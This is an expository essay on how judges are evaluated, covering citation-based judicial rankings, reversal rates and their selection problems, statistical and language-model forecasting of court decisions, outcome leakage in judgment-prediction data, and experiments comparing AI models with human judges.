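Differences in judges' training matter more than differences in their employers. In Kohli's panel, each of the three pairs of models with the most similar errors consisted of models from different companies. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small models, so judges of very different ability can add independent evidence, though the weaker judges also add errors of their own.

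Agreement is also stronger evidence when judges use different methods, as long as those methods lead to different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares ordinary language models, which reason in words before giving a verdict, with models that only output a probability for each possible answer. Rao and Callison-Burch expected the two kinds to make different errors, but when a probability-only model was confidently wrong, the language models made the same error more than 85 per cent of the time. If the errors had been independent, they would have matched about half the time. Among the art historians, the most useful second opinion comes from someone who has studied only the brushwork and never seen the documents, because the dealer's forgeries can't have misled her.

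### What disagreement shows

If every case has one right answer, frequent disagreement limits how accurate judges can be on average, as with the NeurIPS committees. Disagreement also helps identify the particular cases where judges are more likely to be wrong. When Kohli's nine models were unanimous, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, but when they were split, the majority was right only 63.1 per cent of the time. However, disagreement gives no warning when all the judges make the same mistake.

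People can disagree about a question that has an answer. Those who know nothing about tennis will disagree about its rules, and a crowd that includes a few players may look almost as divided. Two judges can also disagree and both be right, as Hume's kinsmen were about the cask. Voters may disagree because they are answering different questions, for example if some choose the candidate they think best for the country and others choose the one who would suit most people.

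The pattern of disagreement can be more informative than the amount. The Guatemalan informants also said which diseases need "hot" remedies and which need "cold" ones, a distinction from traditional medicine. They disagreed far more about this than about contagion, and no single ranking by competence could explain their answers. Romney and colleagues checked whether the town had two rival schools of thought by analysing about half the informants separately, but no single ranking could explain that group's answers either. They concluded that the townspeople had no shared beliefs about hot and cold remedies. Agreement therefore couldn't identify the experts on the subject, although one of the 23 informants might still have known which remedies worked.

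## Rating judges by citations, output and reversals

Appeal judges cite one another's opinions, which leaves a written record of whose reasoning they find useful. A citation is a weak form of agreement, but it is easy to count. In 2004 two American law professors, Stephen Choi and Mitu Gulati, proposed using such counts to help choose Supreme Court justices. In NYU Law's *Judging the judges*, Choi traces the idea to a conversation that one of them had overheard. Two lawyers were comparing possible nominees by their law schools and their views on abortion, although both candidates had almost ten years of work as judges to look at.

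### The tournament of judges

Choi and Gulati (2004), in *Choosing the Next Supreme Court Justice*, ranked 98 judges of the federal appeal courts, which sit one level below the Supreme Court and most of which cover a single region, or circuit. All had joined before 1998 and were still active in June 2003. Choi and Gulati counted only the opinions the judges published from 1998 to 2000, so that longer service gave no advantage.

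Choi and Gulati measured productivity by the number of published opinions. Appeal judges settle most cases with an unpublished ruling, and a published opinion usually takes more work. The average judge published 98 in the three years, and Richard Posner of the Seventh Circuit published 269. But publishing habits differ between circuits, and the Seventh Circuit's judges averaged 185 opinions while the Third Circuit's averaged only 60. To allow for this, they credited each judge with extra opinions equal to the gap between his own circuit's average and the Seventh Circuit's. This raised Samuel Alito, then on the Third Circuit, from 70 to 195.

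To measure quality, Choi and Gulati counted citations from courts outside the judge's circuit up to May 2003, because courts have to follow their own circuit's precedents but cite other circuits by choice. Posner's opinions had 1,406 outside citations, against an average of 417. The final ranking used only each judge's twenty most cited opinions, so that judges wouldn't rank higher just for writing more, and combined this count with how often other judges mentioned that judge by name. On the twenty-opinion count, Sandra Lynch of the First Circuit came first and Posner fourth.

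A judge's rank depends heavily on how citations are counted. Posner's majority opinions averaged 5.5 outside citations each, barely above the average judge's 5.1. Anthony Scirica of the Third Circuit averaged 14.5, but ranked only sixth when the count was limited to each judge's twenty most-cited opinions. That count still favours prolific judges, since the top twenty of 254 opinions will usually have more citations than the top twenty of 50.

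Choi and Gulati measured a judge's independence by taking the share of his disagreements that were with appointees of his own party and subtracting that party's share of the judges on his circuit. Republican presidents had appointed 75 per cent of the Seventh Circuit's judges, so a Republican appointee who ignored party should have about 75 per cent of his disagreements with other Republican appointees. If only 50 per cent were with them, he would score 0.50 − 0.75 = −0.25, a sign of party loyalty. Choi and Gulati treated zero as ideal and marked judges down for a high positive score too. The measure gives little information about judges who rarely disagree. Carl Stewart of the Fifth Circuit came fifth out of 98, although he wrote only two dissents and concurrences (separate opinions that accept the result) in three years.

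They then rescaled the three measures so that each varied by the same amount, and combined them:

score = x × productivity + y × quality − z × (distance from zero on independence), where x + y + z = 1.

Among judges under 65, Posner ranked first with every set of weights Choi and Gulati tried except the one that counted only independence. His colleague Frank Easterbrook usually came second. When they removed these two, the winner was Lynch, J. Harvie Wilkinson, Karen Nelson Moore or David Ebel, depending on the weights. Posner and Easterbrook therefore stand out, but ranking the other judges requires first deciding how much independence should count relative to the number of opinions.

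Choi and Gulati wanted their ranking to make it awkward for a president to nominate the judge ranked 42nd and call her the best qualified, because the public could then ask what his real reason was. They did not expect a president to appoint the top-ranked judge automatically.

### Objections to the counts

Lawrence Solum, a legal philosopher, objected in *A Tournament of Virtue* (2005) that a good judge needs virtues such as wisdom and a sense of justice, which counting opinions can't measure. Choi and Gulati had already conceded that their measures miss integrity and temperament. They thought the American Bar Association, which interviewed nominees and their colleagues, might well assess merit better, but it kept its methods secret. Gulati later told the legal journalist David Lat, in *Trump Judges Are High-Performing ‘Mavericks,’ New Study Claims*, that people who do the visible parts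 of a job well, such as turning up to meetings on time, may be doing the invisible parts well too. This is a fair guess about diligence, but it is a poor guide to justice because a hard-working judge can still be prejudiced.

Bybee and Miles (2005), in *Judging the Tournament*, feared that judges would "judge to the test". Bybee was a judge on the Ninth Circuit, whose rules reserve publication mostly for rulings that add something to the law. A judge who wanted to climb the ranking could publish routine rulings as well, and spend less time on hard cases. Ten short opinions on simple questions would also score higher than one long opinion on a difficult question.

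Choi and Gulati reply that ambitious judges already do something worse, which is to win a president's favour by voting the way the president wants on abortion or the death penalty. They also expected that gaming one measure would lower a judge's score on another, since a judge who spends longer on each opinion to attract citations will write fewer of them. This may be true of citations and output, but nothing in the formula discourages an unnecessary concurrence, which raises a judge's output without changing the result of any case.

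Bybee and Miles also argued that judges who were well known before they joined the bench have more readers, and so more citations. Choi and Gulati replied that a reputation for good analysis is what they were looking for. But status can attract citations regardless of how good the analysis is, and citations gained that way don't show that the reputation is deserved.

Choi and Gulati tested two other explanations. If outrageous opinions attracted the most citations, the top judges should attract the most criticism. But negative citations made up 8.9 per cent of those to the top ten judges, compared with 10.6 per cent for eleven judges in the middle of the ranking. Chief judges, who can keep the most interesting cases, were no more common in the top ten than in the bottom ten. These groups are small, and the test for outrageousness would miss an extreme opinion that like-minded judges cite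 with approval. The effect of the subjects a court handles is harder to rule out. The appeal court in Washington, D.C., hears an unusual number of cases about government agencies, so other circuits may have less reason to cite it, and Choi and Gulati accepted that its judges might need a different score.

Bybee and Miles thought the plan was inconsistent, because if judges are so ideological that politics decides who gets nominated, they probably choose their citations for ideological reasons too. Choi and Gulati had argued that it doesn't matter if Republican judges mostly cite other Republicans, since a president picks from his own party. But this overlooks differences within a party, where judges who please its most committed members may get the most citations.

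Brudney (2005), in *Foreseeing Greatness?*, examined whether the measures could have predicted who would be a good justice. He applied them to Warren Burger and Harry Blackmun, childhood friends whom President Nixon promoted from the appeal courts to the Supreme Court. Each had written about 21 majority opinions a year, which ranked Burger second of 14 judges on his court and Blackmun sixth of 12 on his. They scored about the same on quality, and Burger was ahead on one measure of independence. Yet Blackmun generally has the higher reputation as a justice, partly because his views developed so much on the Court. Brudney thought Burger's independence was an early sign of his aloof and sometimes quarrelsome manner as chief justice.

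Brudney had been Blackmun's law clerk, and two careers are too few to show whether the measures predict anything. But Choi and Gulati hadn't shown that the measures do, and admitted that testing this would be difficult with only nine justices at a time. They did mention Benjamin Cardozo, a much-cited state judge who appears on seven of eight well-known lists of great justices.

Selya (2005) pointed out in *Pulling From the Ranks?* that, even if the measures were good, a president could choose the most ideological of the top fifteen judges and use the ranking as proof of merit. Selya himself had the fourth-highest count of outside citations.

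### Donald Trump's appointees in the tournament

In 2024 Choi and Gulati ran the tournament again with 77 appeal judges who had been 55 or younger in 2020, young enough to hope for a Supreme Court seat. Trump had appointed 43 of them. Lat reports that Trump appointees took nine of the top eleven places for productivity, nine of the top ten for outside citations and seven of the top ten for disagreeing without regard to party. A random draw of ten of the 77 judges would include at least nine Trump appointees only about 2 per cent of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation for the citation result.

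In a draft abstract of *How Different Are the Trump Judges?*, reprinted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Choi and Gulati (2025) wrote that Trump's judges "outperform other judges". In the published version, they wrote more cautiously that Trump's judges "do not underperform". President Biden's appointees had scored worse, but they were new to the job. In *Trump v. Biden Judges*, a follow-up first posted in November 2025, Choi and Gulati (2026) reported that Trump's appointees still "dominate" Biden's.

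The legal news site Above the Law replied that a judge could win this contest by writing separately in every case and steering majority opinions towards conflicts with other circuits. Dissents and concurrences count towards both productivity and independence, and controversy attracts citations. The opinion with the most outside citations in the follow-up was the Fifth Circuit's in *United States v. Rahimi* (2023), which held that the government could not disarm people under domestic-violence restraining orders. The Supreme Court reversed it 8–1 the next year. Choi and Gulati wondered whether the highest counts reflect the luck of being given such a case more than the judge's ability.

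The independence score has a similar weakness. Suppose a judge on the Seventh Circuit of 2000 stood far to the right of all his colleagues and wrote 40 dissents, 30 against Republican appointees and 10 against Democratic ones. He would get a perfect score of 0.75 − 0.75 = 0. Lat asked whether some Trump appointees had scored well this way, and Choi and Gulati agreed that it was possible and needed more research. According to ABA Journal's *Trump-appointed appeals judges are 'superstars' based on 3 measures, study says*, they also acknowledged that some people may think they were "measuring vice rather than virtue".

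Some evidence suggests that judges write separately to get noticed. Larsen and Devins (2026), in *The Judicial Voice on the Courts of Appeals*, interviewed more than 25 federal appeal judges. They describe judges who write concurrences to their own majority opinions, and one, Lawrence VanDyke, who filmed an 18-minute dissent in his chambers to show how to take guns apart. VanDyke had tied for least partisan judge in the 2024 ranking. Larsen and Devins don't condemn all separate opinions, because the threat of a dissent can also restrain a partisan majority.

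*Are Trump Judges Different?* (Klerman 2026) examined votes on the second Trump administration's immigration policies. In the courts below the Supreme Court, Trump appointees aged 55 or younger backed the government in eight of ten votes, and older ones in three of nine. That would fit younger judges hoping for promotion, but the sample is only 19 votes, and an earlier study of religion cases found no such difference. *Does Party Affiliation Trump Appointing President?* (2026), which covers all published appeal opinions, found that Trump appointees voted more conservatively than other Republican appointees, but that panels with Trump appointees did not reach more conservative results. A conservative vote that fails to change the result is a dissent, and writing a dissent raises a judge's productivity.

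### Reversal rates

Lat suggested also counting how often the Supreme Court reverses a judge. A judge's reversal rate is the share of her appealed decisions that a higher court overturns. It seems a better test than citations, because a reversal means a higher court has examined the decision and rejected it. But losing parties don't appeal most decisions, and the ones they do appeal are not typical.

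*The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984), by George Priest and Benjamin Klein, is the classic account of this problem in trials. When both sides can see who will win, they usually settle, so the cases that reach trial are mostly close ones. Priest and Klein showed that, under simple assumptions, each side will win about half of these trials, whichever side the law favours. If appeals worked the same way, a careless judge would face more appeals than a careful one, but the higher court would reverse about half of each judge's appealed decisions.

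Real appeals don't divide so evenly. Federal appeal courts overturn fewer than one in ten of the trial-court decisions they review, while the Supreme Court, which chooses its own cases, overturns about two thirds. Reversal rates also depend on how much money is at stake. If an appeal costs $20,000, someone who stands to gain $100,000 should appeal only if he thinks he has more than a 20 per cent chance of winning, but with $1 million at stake he needs only a little more than 2 per cent. A judge who hears large commercial disputes will therefore face more weak appeals, and have a lower reversal rate, than an equally good judge who hears small ones.

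A judge with a higher reversal rate may make fewer mistakes. Suppose trial judges Hana and Ivan each decide 1,000 cases. Hana explains her rulings fully, so lawyers can see when she has made a mistake and when they have no case. Ivan gives few reasons, so lawyers often appeal even when he is right. The higher court overturns 80 per cent of the wrong decisions it reviews and 10 per cent of the right ones.

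| | Hana | Ivan |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 40 | 100 |
| Appeals against wrong decisions | 30 | 40 |
| Appeals against right decisions | 30 | 160 |
| Reversals of wrong decisions | 24 | 32 |
| Reversals of right decisions | 3 | 16 |
| Reversal rate | 27 of 60 (45%) | 48 of 200 (24%) |

Ivan makes two and a half times as many mistakes as Hana, but his reversal rate is about half of hers. Reversals per 1,000 decisions rank them correctly here, with 27 for Hana and 48 for Ivan. But if the people in Ivan's court were poorer and appealed only a quarter as often, he would have 12 reversals per 1,000 decisions and look better than Hana on this measure too.

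An assessor could avoid the selection problem by giving reviewers a random sample of each judge's decisions, whether or not anyone had appealed. Reviewers as accurate as the higher court would overturn 12.8 per cent of Hana's decisions and 17 per cent of Ivan's. These rates would rank the two judges correctly, but three quarters of Hana's overturned decisions would have been correct, because she made so few mistakes.

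In hard cases, the higher court may be wrong more often than that, or there may be no single right answer. The two lower courts that ruled for Elmer Palmer count as reversed, though most other American courts at first agreed with them. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in 1953 that the Supreme Court is infallible only because it is final.

The higher court's politics can also change a judge's reversal rate without any change in her work. In Klerman's data, Republican appointees on the Supreme Court voted for the government's immigration policies about 70 per cent of the time, and Democratic appointees 17 per cent. A trial judge who blocked one of these policies would be much less likely to be reversed by a court of Democratic appointees.

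A judge can also avoid reversal by being timid. She can follow the nearest precedent even when it fits badly, press the parties to settle, or rest her ruling on findings of fact, which appeal courts seldom disturb. In an American criminal trial without a jury, she can acquit, since the prosecution can't appeal. A judge who takes no risks will also never write a dissent that later becomes law.

Most appeal judges have too few cases before the Supreme Court for their reversal rates to mean much. If the Court overturns two thirds of the decisions it reviews, a typical judge with three cases there has about a 30 per cent chance of having all three overturned.

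### Comparing groups of judges

In 2009 Choi and Gulati ranked state supreme courts with Eric Posner, a law professor and the judge's son. They counted opinions, citations from other states and disagreements between judges of the same party. Baker, Feibelman and Marshall (2009), in *The Continuing Search for a Meaningful Model of Judicial Rankings*, welcomed an alternative to the best-known earlier ranking, a US Chamber of Commerce survey of lawyers that in effect rewarded business-friendly courts. But they compared the new method to ranking seafood restaurants by their distance from the motorway, when diners may care more about parking and most about the fish. Choi, Gulati and Posner defended their method by arguing that a court ranked too low would have a reason to publish better information about itself. Baker and colleagues doubted that anyone would believe that information, just as diners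 might not believe a restaurant's own leaflets about its fish.

Ash and MacLeod (2016), in *Reducing Partisanship in Judicial Elections Can Improve Judge Quality*, used citations to compare ways of choosing judges. Between 1947 and 1994, several American states stopped electing their supreme court judges under party labels. Some switched to elections without labels, and others to merit selection, in which a commission of experts nominates candidates and the governor chooses among them. Ash and MacLeod compared judges who sat on the same court in the same year but had joined it under different systems, and ranked them by how often later cases cited each of their opinions with approval.

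Judges chosen by merit selection ranked higher than colleagues who had won partisan elections. Judges who had won nonpartisan elections also ranked higher than those colleagues, though partly because they wrote opinions in more important cases. Replacing nonpartisan elections with merit selection made no measurable difference, but this estimate was imprecise. Ash and MacLeod suggest that party labels distract voters from candidates' ability.

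Their design deals with several of the objections to the tournament. Colleagues on one court share its publishing habits and its mix of cases, and some courts assign cases at random. South Dakota's, for example, draws them from a cowboy hat. On courts that used a lottery or a rota, the judge's identity still explained about 31 per cent of the variation in citation rank, so differences in the cases judges receive don't fully explain the differences between them. Among the few judges whom bar associations had also rated, those with higher citation ranks had better ratings, but there was no clear link between how much a judge wrote and their rating. Lawyers may admire the same famous judges whom other courts cite, but this would distort a comparison between ways of choosing judges only if one way produced more famous judges for reasons unrelated to their ability.

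Reversals are also more useful for comparing groups. Ash and MacLeod mention a 2019 study of Canadian asylum courts by Norris, which found that judges appointed after a reform made appointments less partisan had fewer reversals than earlier appointees. If both groups hear similar cases and the same reviewers check them, the selection of appeals should affect both about equally.

Counts are better at refuting claims about a single judge than at proving them. If a president praises a nominee's influence and courts outside her circuit have hardly ever cited her, he owes the public an explanation. The 2024 figures likewise refute claims that Trump's appeal judges are idle or that other courts ignore them. But high counts don't show that these judges decide cases better than their colleagues, because a court can cite an opinion dozens of times for being wrong in an interesting way. Promoting judges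 by their counts would be riskier still, because every ambitious judge would then have a reason to write one more concurrence, and the counts would measure ability even less well than they do now.

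## Predicting court decisions and deciding cases well

Colleagues don't cite computer systems that work on legal cases, and higher courts don't reverse them, so researchers often score these systems by how often they match real courts' decisions. This test has a kind of ground truth, because anyone can look up who won. But the record shows only what the court did, so a high score is evidence that a system can predict court decisions, not necessarily that it would decide cases well. Lawyers argued about how these two abilities are related long before they had computers.

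### Holmes's bad man and Hart's scorer

In an 1897 lecture, *The Path of the Law*, Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a judge on Massachusetts's highest court, advised law students to look at the law as a bad man does, who doesn't care about right and wrong but wants to know what the courts will do to him. Holmes said by "the law" he meant prophecies of what the courts will do, and nothing more pretentious. This is a good description of what clients pay lawyers for.

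Hart objected in *The Concept of Law* that the theory of law as a prediction of what courts will do can't describe what a judge does. A judge deciding whether a contract is valid needs reasons for ruling one way or the other, and a forecast of her own ruling isn't one. Hart compared her to the scorer in a game. The scorer's word is final, but he is still trying to apply the scoring rule and can get it wrong. If the rule were that the score is whatever the scorer says, people would be playing a different game, which Hart called "scorer's discretion".

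Judges in lower courts sometimes decide cases by predicting how another court would rule. When an American federal judge has to apply state law on a point that the state's courts haven't settled, she tries to work out how the state's highest court would rule. The judges on that court can't decide the point this way, because no other court has the final say on the state's law.

### Forecasting the Supreme Court

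*The Supreme Court Forecasting Project* (Ruger et al., 2004) compared how well a statistical model and 83 legal experts, most of them professors, predicted the US Supreme Court's decisions in the term that began in October 2002. The experts could use anything they knew. The model used six facts about each case, such as which circuit it came from and whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative. The model predicted 75 per cent of case outcomes correctly, and the experts 59 per cent. For the votes of individual justices, the model was right 67 per cent of the time and the experts 68 per cent.

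A forecaster can match another on votes and still predict more case outcomes correctly, because one vote decides a close case. Someone who predicts eight of the nine votes in a 5–4 case but gets the swing justice wrong scores 89 per cent on votes and names the wrong winner.

Daniel Katz, Michael Bommarito and Josh Blackman (2017) extended the method to nearly two centuries of the Court's cases. Their model combined the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts cases by a series of simple questions. According to the abstract quoted by Best Practice AI, it correctly predicted 70.2 per cent of results and 71.9 per cent of votes. Adam Feldman, who writes about the Court's statistics, notes that it has historically ruled for the petitioner, the side asking it to overturn the decision below, at least 66 per cent of the time. Always guessing "petitioner" would therefore be nearly as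 accurate. Over the past century, the model beat a simple baseline by nearly 5 per cent.

In *The Predictable Court*, Stiglitz (2026) trained a language model on fifteen years of the Court's decisions, filings and oral arguments, then tested it on the term that began in October 2024. The model predicted 82 per cent of results correctly, against 76 per cent for the leading pool of human forecasters, but only 74 per cent of votes, against the forecasters' 80 per cent. The Court decides about 60 argued cases a term, so the model's lead on results amounts to about four cases. Criminal procedure cases were hard for it to predict. It did best, at 90 per cent, on cases decided in June, which are often the most controversial. Such cases often divide the justices along familiar lines, which makes them easier to forecast but no easier to decide well.

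*Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) tested four general-purpose models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on every argued case of a Supreme Court term. All four were released before the term began, so the results can't have been in their training data. Much of their accuracy in predicting individual justices' votes came from patterns in which justices usually vote together. They also predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically charged cases that the Court decided on narrow technical grounds.

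Stiglitz's model is also well calibrated, so results it gives a 75 per cent chance happen about 75 per cent of the time. He relies on this calibration to test Priest and Klein's theory that litigated cases are mostly close ones. The model's estimated chances of reversal cluster a little above 50 per cent, which seems to support the theory. But a forecaster who knew very little and gave every petitioner a 66 per cent chance would be calibrated too, so some cases may look close only because the model can't predict them well.

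Good forecasts help people plan and settle disputes, but Stiglitz warns that they could also stop the law from changing. The cases that change the law are often ones that seem likely to lose under current law, so sensible clients drop them. A forecaster trained on earlier rulings about wills might have advised Elmer Palmer's aunts not to sue.

### Judgments that give away the result

Forecasting is harder to test in courts where researchers can't get the documents that the judges saw. Aletras and colleagues (2016) trained a program on 584 cases from the European Court of Human Rights to identify whether the court had found a violation, and it was right 79 per cent of the time. But the text came from the court's published judgments. Although the researchers removed the part that announced the result, the court already knew the result when it wrote its summary of the facts.

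*Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) cites a review by Medvedeva and McBride of 171 papers that claimed to predict court decisions. Only 12 of them (7 per cent) actually predicted decisions. Many of the others had used the text of the final judgment, which can reveal the outcome. A judge who has decided against an employer tends to describe the facts so that the result makes sense. The text may say that the employer "failed to" do something, or leave out a fact that turned out not to matter.

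Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) measured the problem in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, using 33,158 claims from British employment tribunals. Their models predicted outcomes from short summaries of the facts, which another language model had written with instructions to leave out the outcome. Human experts still found clues to the outcome in about a quarter of the test claims, and the models did better on those. Watson and colleagues then picked out 200 three-word phrases that seemed to reveal the outcome, such as "respondents failed to". A model given only these phrases predicted outcomes better than law PhD students who had read the summaries.

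When they removed the 200 phrases and retrained the model, its performance hardly fell. They conclude that judgments also contain useful information that isn't leakage. They may be right, but some leaks probably survived. The language model they used to choose the phrases agreed with a law professor only 53 per cent of the time in a check on 30 of them. Medvedeva and colleagues (2021) had removed leaks more thoroughly by training models on documents written before the European court's judgments, and performance dropped. Part of that drop may have occurred because early documents can lack facts that the court learned later.

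### A war-crimes appeal and a car crash

Researchers can test how a system decides cases by giving it a case that human judges have already decided under controlled conditions. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, ran the human half of one such experiment. They gave 31 US federal judges a realistic appeal from the war-crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, in four versions that varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether precedent supported the lower court's decision or went against it. Law professors predicted that precedent would matter more than the defendant. Precedent had no detectable effect, while the rate at which judges upheld the decision differed by 45 per cent between the two defendants. The judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy and never mentioned what the defendant was like. Only about eight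 judges saw each version, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024) reports the opposite result for 91 American law students, who followed precedent and ignored sympathy when they decided the same appeal.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the appeal to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which behaved like the students. To make it act more like a judge, they told it to consider sympathy, but it dismissed the sympathetic facts as legally irrelevant. They also asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and it still followed precedent. So on this case GPT-4o applied the law but forecast poorly, whereas Ruger's model forecast well without using any law.

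In the second experiment, reported in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied to a claim for damages from a car crash. In the scenario, half the judges sat in Wyoming, which has a fixed rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. The other half sat in South Dakota, where judges ask which state has the most significant relationship to the dispute, so the parties' shared home state may count for more. When Posner and Saran gave the same problem to OpenAI's GPT-5, it reached the legally correct answer 100 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for the judges.

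Posner and Saran count any departure from the law as an error, but they don't conclude that the model is the better judge. They point out that a judge may depart from the law on purpose, particularly under a flexible standard like South Dakota's. In their earlier paper, they argued that experienced judges are presumably better than law students, so if GPT-4o decides like a student, it is probably worse than a judge. Posner asked in a 2026 lecture, "Would you want law students to be judges?", according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary drafted by Claude and edited by Posner and Saran, describes departures from the rules as an essential feature of judging because they let a judge avoid an unjust result.

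That argument assumes that the judges departed from the law for good reasons, and neither experiment shows this. Experience may make judges wiser, but it may also teach them that they can get away with following their sympathies. A war-crimes defendant's likeable character has little bearing on whether he helped to commit the crimes. In the car-crash case, Klerman and Spamann found no sign that the judges favoured the more sympathetic party, so mercy can't explain their departures. Spamann and Klerman (2023), summarising the work for a law website, did find a tendency to favour plaintiffs. There were only two possible answers, so a judge who tossed a coin would match the law half the time, as would one who always chose the state whose law gave the injured person more. The 52 per cent could come from carelessness, from a settled preference for compensating people, or from both.

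The experiments also can't show that a formalist model is good enough, because neither tested a rule with an appalling result, such as a statute that lets a murderer inherit. Posner thinks judges show their value in such cases.

Not all judges accept his picture of them. In *I'll Be the Judge of That!*, a 2025 conversation with the law professor Rapoport, the bankruptcy judge Norton says that when the law requires a bad result she will "hold my nose and do it", and perhaps add a footnote asking the higher court to reconsider. She may well do so, but the judges in the war-crimes experiment also gave purely legal reasons, and those reasons didn't explain their decisions. Posner thinks this gap between reasons and decisions explains the models' formalism, because they learn law mostly from published opinions, where judges give the official version of how they decide.

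### Rules, justice and reasonableness

Other language models share GPT-4o's formalism. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir 2026) compared three models with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. People balanced the legal rule against what seemed just. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and ignored the law when told to do justice. They were somewhat less rigid when asked to predict what judges would do, but still far more rigid than people. With such a model, whoever writes the instructions decides how much weight to give law and justice, which is the hardest part of a hard case.

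At least some models were more flexible in the five experiments of *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025). Like people, they considered both a rule's wording and its purpose when deciding whether someone had broken it. This is consistent with Katz and Zamir, because a judge can ask what a rule is for without asking whether it is just. But *Not ready for the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) found that models' interpretations of legal texts were unstable and differed from people's. Models also gave fewer guilty verdicts than people in *LLMs as Simulated Jurors*, 21 per cent of the time compared with 49 per cent.

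In much of the law, judges and juries must decide what is reasonable, and here too researchers have used people's answers as the benchmark. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, gave 26 language models and 500 people 25 questions, such as how much notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. About half the people gave the reasonable amount and the rest gave the ideal amount. The models' answers mostly fell within the range of the people's but varied much less. For example, most models gave 24 hours as the notice a landlord should give.

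| Question | People's median | Models' median |
|---|---|---|
| Detaining an immigrant before deportation | 10 days | 90 days |
| Waiting for a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Length of a traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Ban on working for a competitor | 6 months | 12 months |
| Share of a car maker's profits spent on extra safety | 15% | 5% |

Patel and colleagues interpret these answers as favouring government and, more tentatively, corporations. But the models tended to give lower figures than people did for the fee a city can charge for a demonstration permit, which favours the protesters. Some of the gaps may also come from legal knowledge. American immigration law generally gives the government 90 days to deport someone after a final order, and several states require landlords to give 24 hours' notice. The models may have been repeating these rules where the researchers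 wanted a judgment. The people spent about 16 seconds on each question, so their answers are weak evidence that the models were wrong.

The models' answers were also slightly closer to those of respondents who were white, male, older or more educated. A survey can't settle whose answers should count. Patel and colleagues also cite a 2018 study by Kevin Tobia, which found that the amounts people call reasonable tend to fall between what they think is average and what they think is ideal. A forecast of ordinary behaviour would therefore miss part of what "reasonable" means.

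Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, raise an objection like Hart's to judges using AI to predict how the public uses words. In 2024 the federal appeals judge Kevin Newsom asked language models whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, though the answer didn't decide the case. He hoped that models trained on so much everyday writing might show how ordinary people use the word. Pruss and Allen grant, for the sake of argument, that a model could predict this accurately. But they think someone still has to make value choices about whether ordinary usage should settle the matter and which context counts.

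### Copying a court's mistakes

Scoring a system by its match with past rulings treats the rulings as correct. Suppose a judge decides 1,000 disputes between landlords and tenants and gets 100 wrong. In 50 of these she was tired or missed a document, and nobody could have foreseen which. In the other 50 she rejected a good claim because the tenant had no lawyer, which she always takes as a sign of a weak case. One model has learned this habit from her past rulings and otherwise decides correctly, while another decides all 1,000 cases correctly. The first model matches 950 of her rulings and the second matches 900, so the model that repeats her mistake gets the higher score.

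| | Matches the judge | Decides correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Model that copies her habit | 95% | 95% |
| Model that is always right | 90% | 100% |

The test ranks the worse model first. Training on past rulings can smooth out a judge's random mistakes, but it preserves her prejudices because they follow a pattern. All 50 of the first model's mistakes affect tenants without lawyers. In hard cases, more than one answer may be acceptable, so a model that disagrees with the judge may not be wrong.

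Judges have habits that a forecaster can learn. Mahari and Lera (2024), in *Early Career Citations Capture Judicial Idiosyncrasies and Predict Judgments*, studied 112,312 civil suits in American federal trial courts. Courts assign these cases at random, so judges should see much the same mix. Plaintiffs won about 25 per cent overall, but 38 per cent of the judges had plaintiff win rates significantly different from that, compared with about 10 per cent expected by chance. Differences between regions and periods explain part of this, but a judge's past plaintiff win rate still helped predict the next ruling, as did party and workload. A lawyer advising a client should use such facts, but a system that used them to decide the case would repeat the partiality that random assignment is meant to spread evenly.

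Averaging many judges' decisions removes individual habits but keeps shared ones. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared models with human judges on sentencing and used the judges' average sentence as the benchmark. Every model came closer to the average than the judges did. A model can do this fairly easily when judges disagree with one another. If five judges would give 12, 18, 24, 30 and 36 months, their average is 24, and their sentences differ from it by 7.2 months on average. A model that always gives 30 months differs by only 6. The model may still be useful, because it would treat similar offenders alike, but if all five judges are too harsh on burglars, it will be too harsh as well.

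A system that perfectly copied courts' results would also leave out other things courts do. *Observing the Effects of Automating the Judicial System with Behavioral Equivalence* criticises the common assumption that a system can replace a judge if it gives the same decisions and reasons. Posner makes a related point about close calls, where either result would be defensible: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

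### Judges who use an AI assistant

Researchers can avoid the problem of matching past rulings by leaving the decisions to judges and measuring whether AI helps them. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) did this in *Courts of Tomorrow* with 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan. They built JudgeGPT, an assistant that draws on Pakistani statutes and case law, and randomly divided the judges into three groups. The first got JudgeGPT and training in how to use it, the second got JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the third got only the general course.

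Judges with the specific training used the assistant about four times as much as those with the general course. Districts with more of these trained judges resolved more cases. At the median level of exposure, the gain was 1,848 cases a year per district, or 6.3 per cent. The appeal rate fell slightly, and measures of writing quality rose slightly.

The evidence on speed is good because judges were randomly assigned access to the assistant. The evidence on quality is weaker. Losing parties appeal when they expect to gain, so a clearly written judgment may discourage an appeal whether or not it is right. One of the writing measures was a grade from a language model, which might still favour prose polished by another model even though experts had validated it. The chat logs are more reassuring. Judges mostly used JudgeGPT to clarify legal concepts and help with drafting, and the specific training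 moved them away from open-ended legal questions, where a wrong answer is hardest to catch, and towards summarising and improving their own text.

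## Dissents that later became law

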